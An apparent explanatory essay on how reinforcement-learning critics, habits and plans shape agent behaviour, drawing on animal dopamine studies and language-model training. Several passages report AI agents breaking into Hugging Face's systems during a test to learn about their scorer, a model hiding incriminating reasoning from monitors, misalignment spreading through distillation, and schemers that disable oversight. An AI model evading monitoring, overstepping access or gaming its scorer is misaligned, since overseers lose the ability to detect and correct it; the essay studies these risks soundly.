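Developers also rely on written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and its usefulness for this is called monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. The Stack quotes the more detailed system card as describing a "substantial decrease".

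OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better, but less informative reasoning could also lower the number of flags if the checks relied on that reasoning.

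A researcher who relies on written reasoning to distinguish habits from plans faces the same problem. If newer models write down fewer of their reasons, more of their plans will look like habits. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had already called such monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper they co-wrote.

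A change in architecture could widen the gap. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra does some of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited this and accused the original report of causing undue alarm. If a model worked out a purpose entirely in this form, the purpose would leave no trace in the text, even if the model had derived it afresh from the prompt.

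### Inferring motives after a real incident

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later studied why, using the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

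About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many agents in the test had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. They also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they reached their answers, and they hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face.

The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several tags. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had carried out most or all of the attack.

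The agents' interest in the scorer looks like a plan worked out during the task. It depended on a false belief they had formed by reading a paper about the test, so training is unlikely to have taught them that this information was useful. One agent's behaviour also resembled the result of a devaluation test. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task, and it seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection. This is only one case, and the investigators inferred the motive afterwards.

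Other behaviour looks more like habit. Many agents joined the attack without a clear account of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. They also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to help others. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain this.

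The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model. The incident therefore provides no evidence about the effect of a critic. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether developers can trace misbehaviour to the reinforcement-learning runs that reinforced it.

### Habits learned by imitation

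A model can also acquire a habit without receiving a reward. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The basic update is the policy update from reinforcement learning with every score set to 1, so it makes the student more likely to do whatever the teacher did.

In the key-and-chest maze, a single demonstration of taking the key raises an untrained student's probability of taking it from 50% to about 73%, whether or not the teacher then opened the chest. This assumes that the student's policy is a table of preferences and the learning rate is 1. Rewards influence the student only through the teacher's choices, and the student copies the teacher's useless habits with the lamp just as readily.

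Imitation can still teach a student what a means is for if the examples show it. Suppose the teacher copies folders only when there is no automatic backup. If the examples include folders with and without automatic backups, the student can learn when to make a copy, but if none of the folders has one, it sees only that the teacher always makes a copy. When the examples include the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns to write similar reasons, whether or not they influence its own choices.

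A model can sometimes learn a habit from examples that do not show it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then trained a student model on the teacher's responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. When asked about topics related to the trait, the student could show the same preference.

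*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass to a student model in the same way, even after filtering has removed every meaningful reference to the trait, and demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks. Rewriting the data does not reliably prevent it either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found traits can survive faithful paraphrasing and even pass through text that contradicts them.

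*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that shift a network's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its activations. The paper finds that a student trained on a steered teacher's outputs learns a vector pointing in a similar direction to the teacher's. This shift helps the student match the teacher's number sequences, but it also changes what it writes about other subjects.

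This explanation fits the main known limit of the effect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that researchers do not observe subliminal learning when the teacher and student come from different starting models. A direction that means "cats" in one network may mean nothing in an unrelated one. Ordinary imitation doesn't have this limit, because the examples themselves show the habit.

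A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can acquire a habit that the teacher learned with the help of a critic, even if the student's own training used neither a critic nor a reward. When a model has been trained on another model's outputs, knowing how developers ran its reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to trace such a habit. To check for subliminal learning, developers could train a second student on the same data, starting from a model unrelated to the teacher. If only the related student acquires the habit, the visible content of the data probably isn't the cause.

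## Animals that act without consulting value

Psychologists used the distinction between habits and plans to explain animal behaviour long before anyone applied it to language models. In animals, experimenters can change what a reward is worth and silence part of the brain before or after learning.

### How a click acquires worth

A dog that often hears a click just before it gets food will later learn new behaviour that produces only the click. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Something with no worth of its own acquires worth by predicting something that has it, just as the key does in the maze. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, describe the process with two updates:

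change in v(action) = α [u(next) + w(next) − v(action)]

change in w(now) = α [u(next) + w(next) − w(now)]

Here v is the estimated worth of an action, u is the built-in worth of a state (such as eating), w is the worth a state has acquired, and α is the learning rate. In the key-and-chest maze, where only an opened chest has built-in worth, w is the same quantity as the critic's V. Without the w terms, the animal would learn only the last action in a sequence.

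The second update is a one-step critic, so the dog's behaviour suggests that animals have something like a critic while they learn. REINFORCE could also teach a long sequence, but it would learn nothing from a click that was never followed by food.

Many neuroscientists place the actor and the critic in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on dopamine signals, notes that actor-critic models have been especially prominent in this research. In the usual version, the ventral (lower) striatum is the critic and the dorsal (upper) striatum is the actor. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries the one-step score δ that trains both.

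### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

If the actor chooses without using the critic, an animal should sometimes keep working for a reward it no longer wants. To test this, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, they then put the rat off the food, for instance by making it ill after it eats some. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn from pressing that it now dislikes the food.

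Rats with little training usually press a lever less once they no longer value the outcome, but some keep pressing after long training. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on habit research, describes studies in which extensively trained animals persisted after the outcome had lost its worth or after the action had stopped producing it.

The rat may keep pressing the lever because it has stored a value for pressing, which stays high until further pressing lowers it. Or it may have stored only a tendency to press, with no value attached. In both cases the rat acts without consulting the current worth of the food, so the test cannot distinguish an outdated value from the absence of one.

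The result can also depend on how thoroughly experimenters devalue the outcome. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue linked to an outcome prompts actions that produce that outcome. Weak devaluation, such as feeding the subject until it was full, did not change the cue's effect, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. These experiments differ from the lever test, but they suggest that some habits look insensitive to value only because the value has changed too little.

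### Habits that grow by repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that repetition strengthens habits, whatever the actions lead to. A simple rule of this kind gives each action in a situation a strength h between 0 and 1:

h ← h + α (1 − h) for the action taken

h ← h + α (0 − h) for every other action

If taking the key starts with a strength of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the strength reaches 0.94 after 20 repetitions, even if every chest is empty. Devaluing the chest's contents does not change the strength. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports that the researchers tested the idea in a computer simulation, not on living animals.

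Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy optimization as a minimal model of how animals learn from the consequences of their actions. Their proposal is value-free in a weaker sense, because reward still trains the policy. For a policy stored as a table of preferences, the two ideas differ by a single factor. REINFORCE changes the preference for the chosen action by

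learning rate × (return − baseline) × (1 − π(a | s))

The last factor is 1 minus the probability the policy gave to the action taken. Learning by repetition keeps this factor and drops the one that depends on reward. It therefore has the same form as the imitation update used in distillation, except that the animal imitates itself.

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues that policy-gradient methods can act without an explicit value but need one to learn, because the standard objective is defined in terms of value. This is a fair objection to any claim that such an animal learns without evaluating anything. But REINFORCE can evaluate an attempt by the reward that followed it, so the objection does not show that the animal must store a separate value for each step, such as holding the key.

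There is some evidence that people learn by repetition. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices produced stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

### A policy-learning model of nine mice

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, compared policy learning with value learning in mice new to the task. Nine thirsty mice, with their heads held still, heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they had done. Over hundreds of trials they learned to collect the water sooner, partly by starting to lick before it arrived.

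The researchers fitted a value-learning model and a REINFORCE-type policy-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. They compared the models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model makes the observed behaviour more probable. The policy-learning model scored lower by 252.6 ± 70.8 across the nine mice (P < 0.01). It was also less brittle, with a median difference in fit of about 3,800. Extra parameters cannot explain the better fit, but the comparison covers only one model of each kind on one simple task.

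Coddington and colleagues then built a more detailed neural-network model of the mice. It learns from the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and a prediction of its performance, which comes from the policy's own output when the water arrives. The model therefore has a baseline without a separate critic. Choi and colleagues similarly estimate a baseline for language models from the policy's activations.

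In this model, dopamine sets how much the mouse learns from a trial, while a separate error signal sets the direction of the change. To test this, the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, which roughly doubled the natural dopamine response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked early, and six only on trials when they had not.

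The first group ended up licking less before the water arrived and the second group more, a significant difference (P = 0.002). The network model had predicted this result. On trials with early licking, mice tended to collect the water slightly later than expected, so the error was negative, and a higher learning rate would make them learn more from it. On trials without early licking, the error tended to be positive. If dopamine had instead reinforced whatever the mouse had just done, the first group should have learned to lick early more often.

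Longer, stronger stimulation reversed the effect, so stimulating mice after early licking made them lick more. Stimulation several times the size of a natural response also taught the brain to respond to a light that predicted the stimulation, as value learning would, but reward-sized stimulation did not. Some earlier evidence that dopamine teaches value may therefore come from unnaturally strong stimulation.

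The experiment is better evidence about dopamine than about whether mice have a critic. If dopamine sets the learning rate, it cannot also be the critic's error signal in this task, but some other signal could carry that error. Coddington and colleagues suggest that policy and value learning may run in parallel. They propose that the ventral striatum, the usual candidate for the critic, is part of the actor.

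### Dopamine signals for unexpected actions

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a signal that could train habits by repetition. Their mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to choose the left or right port to get a reward. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum.

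Dopamine rose there when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The response shrank as the mouse learned which movement followed which sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, because the movement was no longer predictable. A larger or smaller reward than expected made no significant difference. This pattern matches an action prediction error, the gap 1 − π(a | s) in the formula above.

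Stimulating this dopamine signal while mice made a choice did not affect that choice, but it made them more likely to repeat it later in the session. Stimulating it when the outcome arrived did not make them more likely to repeat the choice. The signal therefore seems to strengthen the link between a sound and a movement regardless of the reward.

Action prediction errors can't teach the task by themselves. In the researchers' simulation, a controller trained only on these errors started by choosing at random and learned to keep doing so. An actor and critic trained on reward could learn the task, and they learned it faster when this controller was added. Once rewarded choices became frequent, the controller strengthened them too.

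Tests on living mice fitted this account. Inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly affected choices once the mice were above about 65% correct. In the simulation, control passed to the repetition controller because the researchers let the actor's learned preferences decay when rewards were mostly predictable, while the critic kept its values. The trained agent therefore still stored the worth of its choices, but the controller that mostly determined its actions did not use that information.

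Greenstreet and colleagues point out that these habits are related to value, because they form when an animal repeats actions it first took to get rewards. In primates, similar associations can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. A habit can therefore preserve a useful choice, but not the reason for it, long after the rewards have stopped.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, even in some of the same mice. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* reports that dopamine in the auditory part of the striatum responds to tones, and more strongly to a reward than to no reward, but Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response to sound and very little to outcomes. Both studies conclude that the signal is not a reward prediction error.

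### Silencing the supposed critic

If the ventral striatum is only a critic, silencing it during learning should prevent learning, and silencing it afterwards should leave performance intact. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2007) tested this in rats that used two odours to choose an arm of a Y-shaped maze. The rats had three training sessions of 20 trials each, then a test. The researchers injected muscimol, which temporarily stops neurons from firing, either before each training session or only before the test.

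| Area silenced | During training only | During the test only |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum (supposed critic) | Rats still performed poorly when tested without the drug | Mild impairment |
| Dorsal striatum (supposed actor) | Rats chose poorly in training but recovered almost fully at the test | Mild impairment |

Rats that lost the supposed critic after learning therefore kept most of their performance, as the actor-critic account predicts. Their mild impairment suggests that the ventral striatum also helps them act. A second drug, which blocks a common form of learning-related change in neurons, separated learning from acting more clearly. It impaired learning when given in the ventral striatum during training, but did not reduce accuracy when given there only before the test.

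The result for the dorsal striatum is harder to reconcile with the theory. Rats trained while a drug silenced this area chose correctly 54% of the time in their third session, close to chance, but 83% of the time when tested without the drug. They matched untreated rats on the first five test trials, so they must have learned the task during training, while the dorsal striatum was silenced. Yet the dorsal striatum is supposed to be the actor, and in an actor-critic system the critic works by training the actor. Atallah and colleagues therefore propose that the ventral striatum acts as a "director" that learns what the task requires and guides the dorsal striatum.

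Another of their experiments shows that learning a cue's value in one setting may not give an animal a policy for acting on it in another. The researchers placed rats in boxes that held either one odour and food or another odour and no food. To check that this training worked, they put one group of rats back in the boxes, and these rats stayed longer with the rewarded odour. A separate group with the same training had to choose between the odours in the maze instead, and picked the rewarded odour on only 55% of their first five trials, not significantly better than chance.

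Brain areas other than critics can also be needed for learning but not afterwards. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, trained rats on a task that produces highly stereotyped movements. The rats needed the pathway from the motor cortex to the striatum to learn the skill, but silencing it afterwards had no effect. Silencing the pathway from the thalamus to the striatum disrupted the learned movements. The motor cortex is not usually considered a critic, so silencing experiments alone cannot show that an area stores value.

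### Habits as sequences

Some apparent habits may be sequences of actions that an animal or person runs as a unit. Someone tying their shoes decides once to tie them and doesn't evaluate each loop. The sequence can have a value even if the actions inside it have none. In the maze, "take the key, then open the chest" could have a value of 1 without the agent storing any value for the key. RLOO similarly treats a whole answer as one action.

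Dezfouli and Balleine have argued that action sequences chosen by planning explain behaviour that others attribute to stored action values. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested this by giving people a task with two consecutive choices. The first choice leads to one of two screens, the usual one 80% of the time, and the second choice determines the chance of a reward.

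Suppose a person chooses left, reaches the less likely screen and wins. A planner should choose right next time, because right usually leads to that screen. Someone who relies on a stored value for "left" will choose left again. A planner who had chosen "left, then right" as a unit might also choose left again, because the unit was rewarded and the planner ignored the screen in between.

Morris and Cushman tested whether behaviour that looks like habit comes from planned sequences of actions or from stored values. They replaced a reward that people either won or did not with scores from −5 to 5. In their simulations, planned sequences and stored values then no longer produced the same choices. Their participants showed evidence of both. Planned sequences therefore explain some behaviour that looks like habit, but they do not account for all the evidence that people use stored values.

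*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (Turner, Svegborn and colleagues, 2022) found that rats learned a five-step sequence faster when their dorsomedial striatum was not working. Researchers often associate this area with goal-directed behaviour, so planning may sometimes slow the formation of an automatic sequence.

### What persistence does not rule out

Rats can also infer the value of a cue that has never been paired with a reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) used a task called sensory preconditioning in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. In the task's standard form, an animal learns that one neutral cue follows another, then learns that the second cue predicts food, and is finally presented with the first cue again. In this final test, dopamine in part of the ventral striatum reflected the value the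 rats had inferred. Repeating old actions cannot explain this, because the rats had to connect the first cue to food through the second.

Mice also appear to track outcomes when a task changes. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues (2024) found that after a rule change, mice discarded what they had learned and reset their expectations about outcomes.

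A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants shows that a learned action can continue without access to the food's current value. The rat may still have information about the food and the lever in a part of its brain that no longer controls the pressing, so its behavior does not show that it never represented the food or that it has forgotten what the lever was for.

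## Agents that keep their critic

An artificial agent, unlike the rat at the lever, can use an estimate of worth each time it acts if engineers keep the critic after training and let it score the options. This is easier with a language model than with the maze agent. The maze agent also needed a one-step model to predict the result of each action, whereas the result of adding a token is always known.

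### Looking ahead with the critic's values

In 2023, most engineers who trained a language model with PPO deployed only the policy, and many never saved the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide Monte-Carlo tree search, the kind of look-ahead that the AlphaGo programs used to play Go. Before choosing each token, their program runs a fixed number of simulations, each with four stages:

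1. **Select.** Starting from the text so far, the program follows the token with the highest Q(s, a) + c π(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)), and repeats this until it reaches a text it has not yet evaluated. N counts earlier visits, s′ is the text with the token added, and c is a constant. The formula favours tokens that have led to high values, that the policy finds probable or that the search has rarely tried.
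2. **Expand.** The program adds the policy's most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The critic estimates the value of the new text. If the text is complete, the program uses the actual reward instead.
4. **Back up.** The program updates the visit counts and average values along the path back to the start.

It then chooses the next token according to how often the simulations visited each one.

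A badly trained maze agent might take the key only 10% of the time but open the chest 80% of the time once it has the key. An accurate critic gives a value of 0.8 to "chest with key", 0 to "chest without key" and 0.08 to the start. In a search with c = 1 and 50 simulations, the first six simulations skip the key, because the policy favours that action, and return a value of 0. The seventh takes the key, and the other 43 do the same because of the high value found on that branch. An agent that chooses actions in proportion to their visits therefore takes the key 88% of the time, although its policy has not changed.

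Liu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks.

| Task and measure | Policy alone | Policy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative text positively: success rate | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Continue a positive text negatively: success rate | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Avoid toxic text: average worst toxicity (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Write facts that help answer questions: accuracy | 58.7% | 59.1% |
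| Give helpful and harmless replies: average reward | 1.72 | 1.75 |

The gains were large for tone and toxicity but small for the other two tasks. Much of the benefit came from looking ahead. When Liu and colleagues sampled 50 complete continuations and used the critic to choose one, the success rate for tone hardly changed.

They also tried using the critic without search. For each token, the critic scored the policy's top candidates, and the program sampled one according to those scores. The average reward for chatbot replies fell to 0.89, about half of what the policy achieved alone. This procedure ignored the policy's own preferences among the candidates, which may explain part of the fall. But the fall also fits the finding by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a PPO critic was close to chance at picking the best of five next steps.

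Replacing the critic with the reward model, which is less reliable on unfinished text, lowered the average reward for replies to 1.70, slightly below the average for the policy alone.

The main drawback is the extra computation. With 50 simulations per token, each running both the policy and a critic of the same size, generating text takes roughly 100 times as long. Reusing parts of the search tree for the next token reduces this somewhat.

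### Choosing among finished answers

Critic-free training produces no critic to keep, so Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained the policy to judge answers as well as write them. Reinforcement learning already produces many answers that a checker has marked correct or incorrect. Their method, RLⱽ, uses these answers to train the model to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer is correct. After training, the probability the model assigns to "Yes" is used as the answer's score.

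The scores can serve as weights in a vote. Suppose a model answers a problem four times. Three attempts give 12, with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and one gives 15, with a score of 0.9. Picking the highest-scoring attempt gives 15, but weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and gives 12, by 1.0 to 0.9.

With 512 attempts per problem, RLⱽ was 4 percentage points more accurate on MATH-500 than the same base method with a model that judged its own answers without being trained to do so. On physics questions, which were outside its training subject, the gain was more than 10%. Most of the models had only 1.5 billion parameters.

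Learning to judge sometimes made the model worse at solving problems. Under GRPO, giving more weight to judging raised the model's accuracy at judging from about 50% to 80%, but lowered its accuracy at solving problems from about 54% to 35%. With a leave-one-out baseline, a moderate weight improved both. Sareen and colleagues also tried adding a separate output for the score, similar to a value head, but the model then did worse at both tasks than when it gave its judgements in words.

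For comparison, they trained a model with PPO and used its critic to choose among finished answers. Averaging the critic's values over the whole answer worked better than using the last value, but not as well as RLⱽ. A trained judge like RLⱽ's doesn't replace a critic for studying instrumental worth, because it scores only finished answers and can't show how much an intermediate step helped.

### Reward models that score unfinished answers

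Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from a reward model and trains it to do a critic's work too. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which someone preferred, and training uses only its score at the last token. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the usual loss:

lookahead penalty = Σ (score at this token − final score)²

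smoothness penalty = Σ (score at this token − score at the next token)²

With both penalties, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. Squared error is smallest when the earlier score equals the average of its targets. If answers that begin in a certain way end with a score of 1 half the time and 0 half the time, the best score for that beginning is 0.5. Each intermediate score therefore moves towards the expected final score. The first penalty has the same form as training a critic on whole returns, and the second has the same form as bootstrapping.

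Nikulkov measured how often the model scored the preferred answer higher after reading only the first half of each answer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 93.5%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model improved only from 48.0% to 63.5%. The scores are still not exact expectations, because their errors remained correlated with the scores. However, bias and error shrank as the model read more of the answer.

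TCRM also learned to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning without labels for individual steps. It scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, a test of locating such errors, compared with 43.2 for the best rival trained only on outcomes. A much larger model trained with step labels scored 78.3.

Because TCRM estimates value, Nikulkov used a single frozen copy as both reward model and critic during PPO training. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, while reward stayed similar. Using one model for both also makes the critic easy to keep, because developers often save the reward model anyway.

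### Inspecting a critic

A critic that scores every token shows where an agent's prospects change. If reward comes only at the end, the one-step score δ is the change in the critic's score from one token to the next.

Nikulkov demonstrates this with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. One answer gave 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the correct ones that followed. In another answer, the score fell when the list continued to an eleventh number. An ordinary reward model's scores fluctuated too much to locate the mistake.

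This is a single prompt with an easily recognised error. Like the false salary in the job-interview summary, it does not test instrumental worth. The curve shows where the expected result changed, but the reader has to work out why.

Researchers could inspect instrumental worth by changing one means at a time. For a maze with three chests, they could give the critic the same scene with two, three and four keys in the inventory. If the critic's value estimate rises with the fourth key, it overrates surplus keys. Langosco and colleagues inspected the CoinRun critic in a similar way and found that it assigned value to the end wall, although the policy ran past the wall when it could.

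### Does an agent's critic contain its goals?

Seth Herd argues in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that human values may largely be the outputs of a critic in the brain. On this view, if someone values freedom, their critic responds to the concept of freedom much as a hungry mouse's dopamine system responds to a light that predicts food. The same critic would assign worth to useful subgoals, such as breaking a programming problem into pieces. Deeply held values and the worth of subgoals would then lie on one continuum.

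Herd thinks a similar critic would make an AI system's goals easier to read and edit. Developers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the concepts this activates to the critic. He says they would still have to choose the right goal, find the concepts that represent it and stop the values from drifting later. He also says that the precise evidence comes mostly from animals predicting simple rewards over short periods, and that applying it to abstract human ideas is an extrapolation.

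A critic that responds to ideas might also reward a person for merely imagining good things, so one commenter on Herd's post doubted that such an open-ended critic could work. Herd replied that imagined outcomes probably produce weaker signals than real ones, and that experience corrects the error. Someone who daydreams about food all afternoon is hungry by evening, which should lower the value of daydreaming.

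Herd considers his view consistent with that of Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work. Byrnes places motivation in a learned value function that evaluates thoughts and plans while the agent considers them. When such an agent imagines going down the tunnel in the maze, it also imagines having the key at the chest, and the value of that outcome can make the plan attractive even if the agent has never tried it.

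Alex Turner emphasises the policy instead. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens certain ways of acting and doesn't automatically become something the agent wants. Suppose a developer rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot earns these rewards, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and lead the robot to pick it up. Training won't necessarily strengthen thoughts about reward. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it may not want to press it.

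Turner also answers the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when the rubbish is in the bin, then training selects equally for putting rubbish in the bin. This reply is weaker when reward doesn't always match task success during training. If an agent can often earn slightly more by working out what its human rater will approve of than by only doing the task, training would favour that reasoning.

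Turner accepts that a trained agent can have goals, and thinks the robot might plan intelligently to get rubbish put away. But he claims that the agent need not represent the reward function as its goal, and that developers should study which computations training has built.

### Heroin and errors passed to the actor

Another commenter challenged Herd's view with the example of heroin. The drug would strongly excite a person's reward system, yet most people don't want it. The commenter argued that this aversion is stored in the actor, as a result of what the critic has rewarded over the person's life. Someone who examined only the reward circuitry would miss it.

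Herd replied that both parts probably contain some of the information, and that what the person decides depends on how they think about it. Someone who thinks ahead imagines withdrawal and a ruined life, which the critic values very negatively. Someone who considers only the first dose may get a high estimate. He agreed that habits can run without the critic, at least until the action is complete.

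The example also conflates reward and value. Heroin might produce a large reward if the person took it, but a critic learns from experience and generalisation, so the critic of someone who has never tried heroin might not predict that reward. Inspecting that critic would then reveal neither the danger of the drug nor the full reason for avoiding it.

An actor can also absorb the critic's mistakes during training. Suppose a red key and a plain key open the same chest, but the critic overrates holding the red one by 0.2. The one-step score for taking the red key is then 0.2 too high, so the policy learns to prefer that key. At λ = 0.95 the excess is 0.01, and at λ = 1 it is 0. Correcting or deleting the critic afterwards will not remove a preference the policy has already learned.

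As in CoinRun, the actor and critic can still be inconsistent with each other in situations that did not occur in training, which limits how much an inspector can infer about one from the other.

### Different motives with the same behaviour

The behavioural selection model, an account of AI motivations that Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, does not depend on where goals are stored. It asks which patterns of thought cause actions that lead training to preserve those same patterns. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed:

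- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to keep their influence over the model's behaviour, for its own sake.
- Schemers want that influence because it would help them achieve some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as passing tests or flattering the user.

Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges would all behave the same way during training, including cheating whenever cheating increases reward, but they could act very differently after deployment. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to obtain reward, and a schemer might try to disable oversight. A kludge is less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

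This is the same ambiguity as with the key-hoarding agent, but with higher stakes. A critic does not remove the ambiguity, because it also scores actions without regard to the motive behind them. If the agent consulted its critic, the critic could help an inspector, because a schemer's critic might assign a high value to escaping oversight. But training a critic only to predict task reward would not lead it to assign that high value, even if the policy were scheming.

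The follow-up post warns that the model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change when it reflects on them, and that these changes could matter more than selection. The post also predicts that motives will change during deployment as AI systems gain memory and communicate with one another.

### Whether the agent consults a value function

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of agent.

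| Position | Agent it describes | Role of the value function when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | A brain-like agent with both plans and habits | Judges predicted outcomes, but habits can bypass it |
| Byrnes | A brain-like agent that plans | Judges thoughts and plans |
| Turner | A policy trained with methods such as PPO or REINFORCE | None is required |
| Behavioural selection | Any system whose training selects by behaviour | Left open |

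Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his argument to policy-gradient training without a model of the environment. That argument covers a language model deployed without its critic. Editing the discarded critic would not change what the model does, so any goals it has must be in the policy. Herd's proposal needs an agent that still uses its critic when deployed, such as the search program of Liu and colleagues.

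Even in an agent that keeps its critic, editing the critic works only where the search depends on it. If developers set the critic's value for "chest with key" to 0, the search in the maze would take longer to favour the key, but it would still do so within the 50 simulations because one of them would open the chest and find the actual reward. In a long text, few simulations reach the end, so the edited value would have much more influence.

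Herd also says the critic is in charge even of habits, which don't depend on planning, because it trained the actor that produces them. For language models, this fairly describes one-step methods, but not training at λ = 1 or with GRPO.

Researchers still disagree about what a policy network learns for itself. If the network contains an estimate of value and uses it to choose between plans, Byrnes's description could apply to a model without a separate critic. The experiments on value neurons leave this possible, but researchers have not shown that changing such an estimate redirects the model's choices. Even if it did, developers would first have to find the estimate, whereas a separate critic outputs one that is already labelled.

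### The limits of a kept critic

Even when an agent keeps its critic, the critic outputs only a single number, with no record of the reward behind it. Combining the critic with the policy recovers that reward only if the critic is accurate for that policy.

A frozen critic loses that accuracy as further training changes the policy. Using the critic for search has a similar effect, because the agent no longer acts as the policy alone would. In the earlier example, the critic gives the start a value of 0.08, which is correct for the policy alone, but an agent that uses the search for its first choice takes the key 88% of the time and can expect a return of about 0.7.

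In practice, moderate changes to the policy may do little harm. Nikulkov's frozen TCRM remained useful throughout PPO training, although the policy also moved 26% less from its reference than in the ordinary run, which made the test easier. Sareen and colleagues found that a judge trained on one model's answers also worked on the original base model's answers, beating simple majority voting by 5%. This is weaker evidence about critics, because the value of an unfinished answer depends on which model completes it, while a finished answer is correct or incorrect regardless of which model wrote it.

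Search can also amplify the critic's errors, because it looks for whatever the critic scores highest. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of simulations and branches, the texts generally met the goal more often but became less fluent. They also warn that someone who tampered with the critic could steer a model into writing harmful text that its policy would not have produced alone. An attacker could change an agent's goals with the same access that would let developers correct them.
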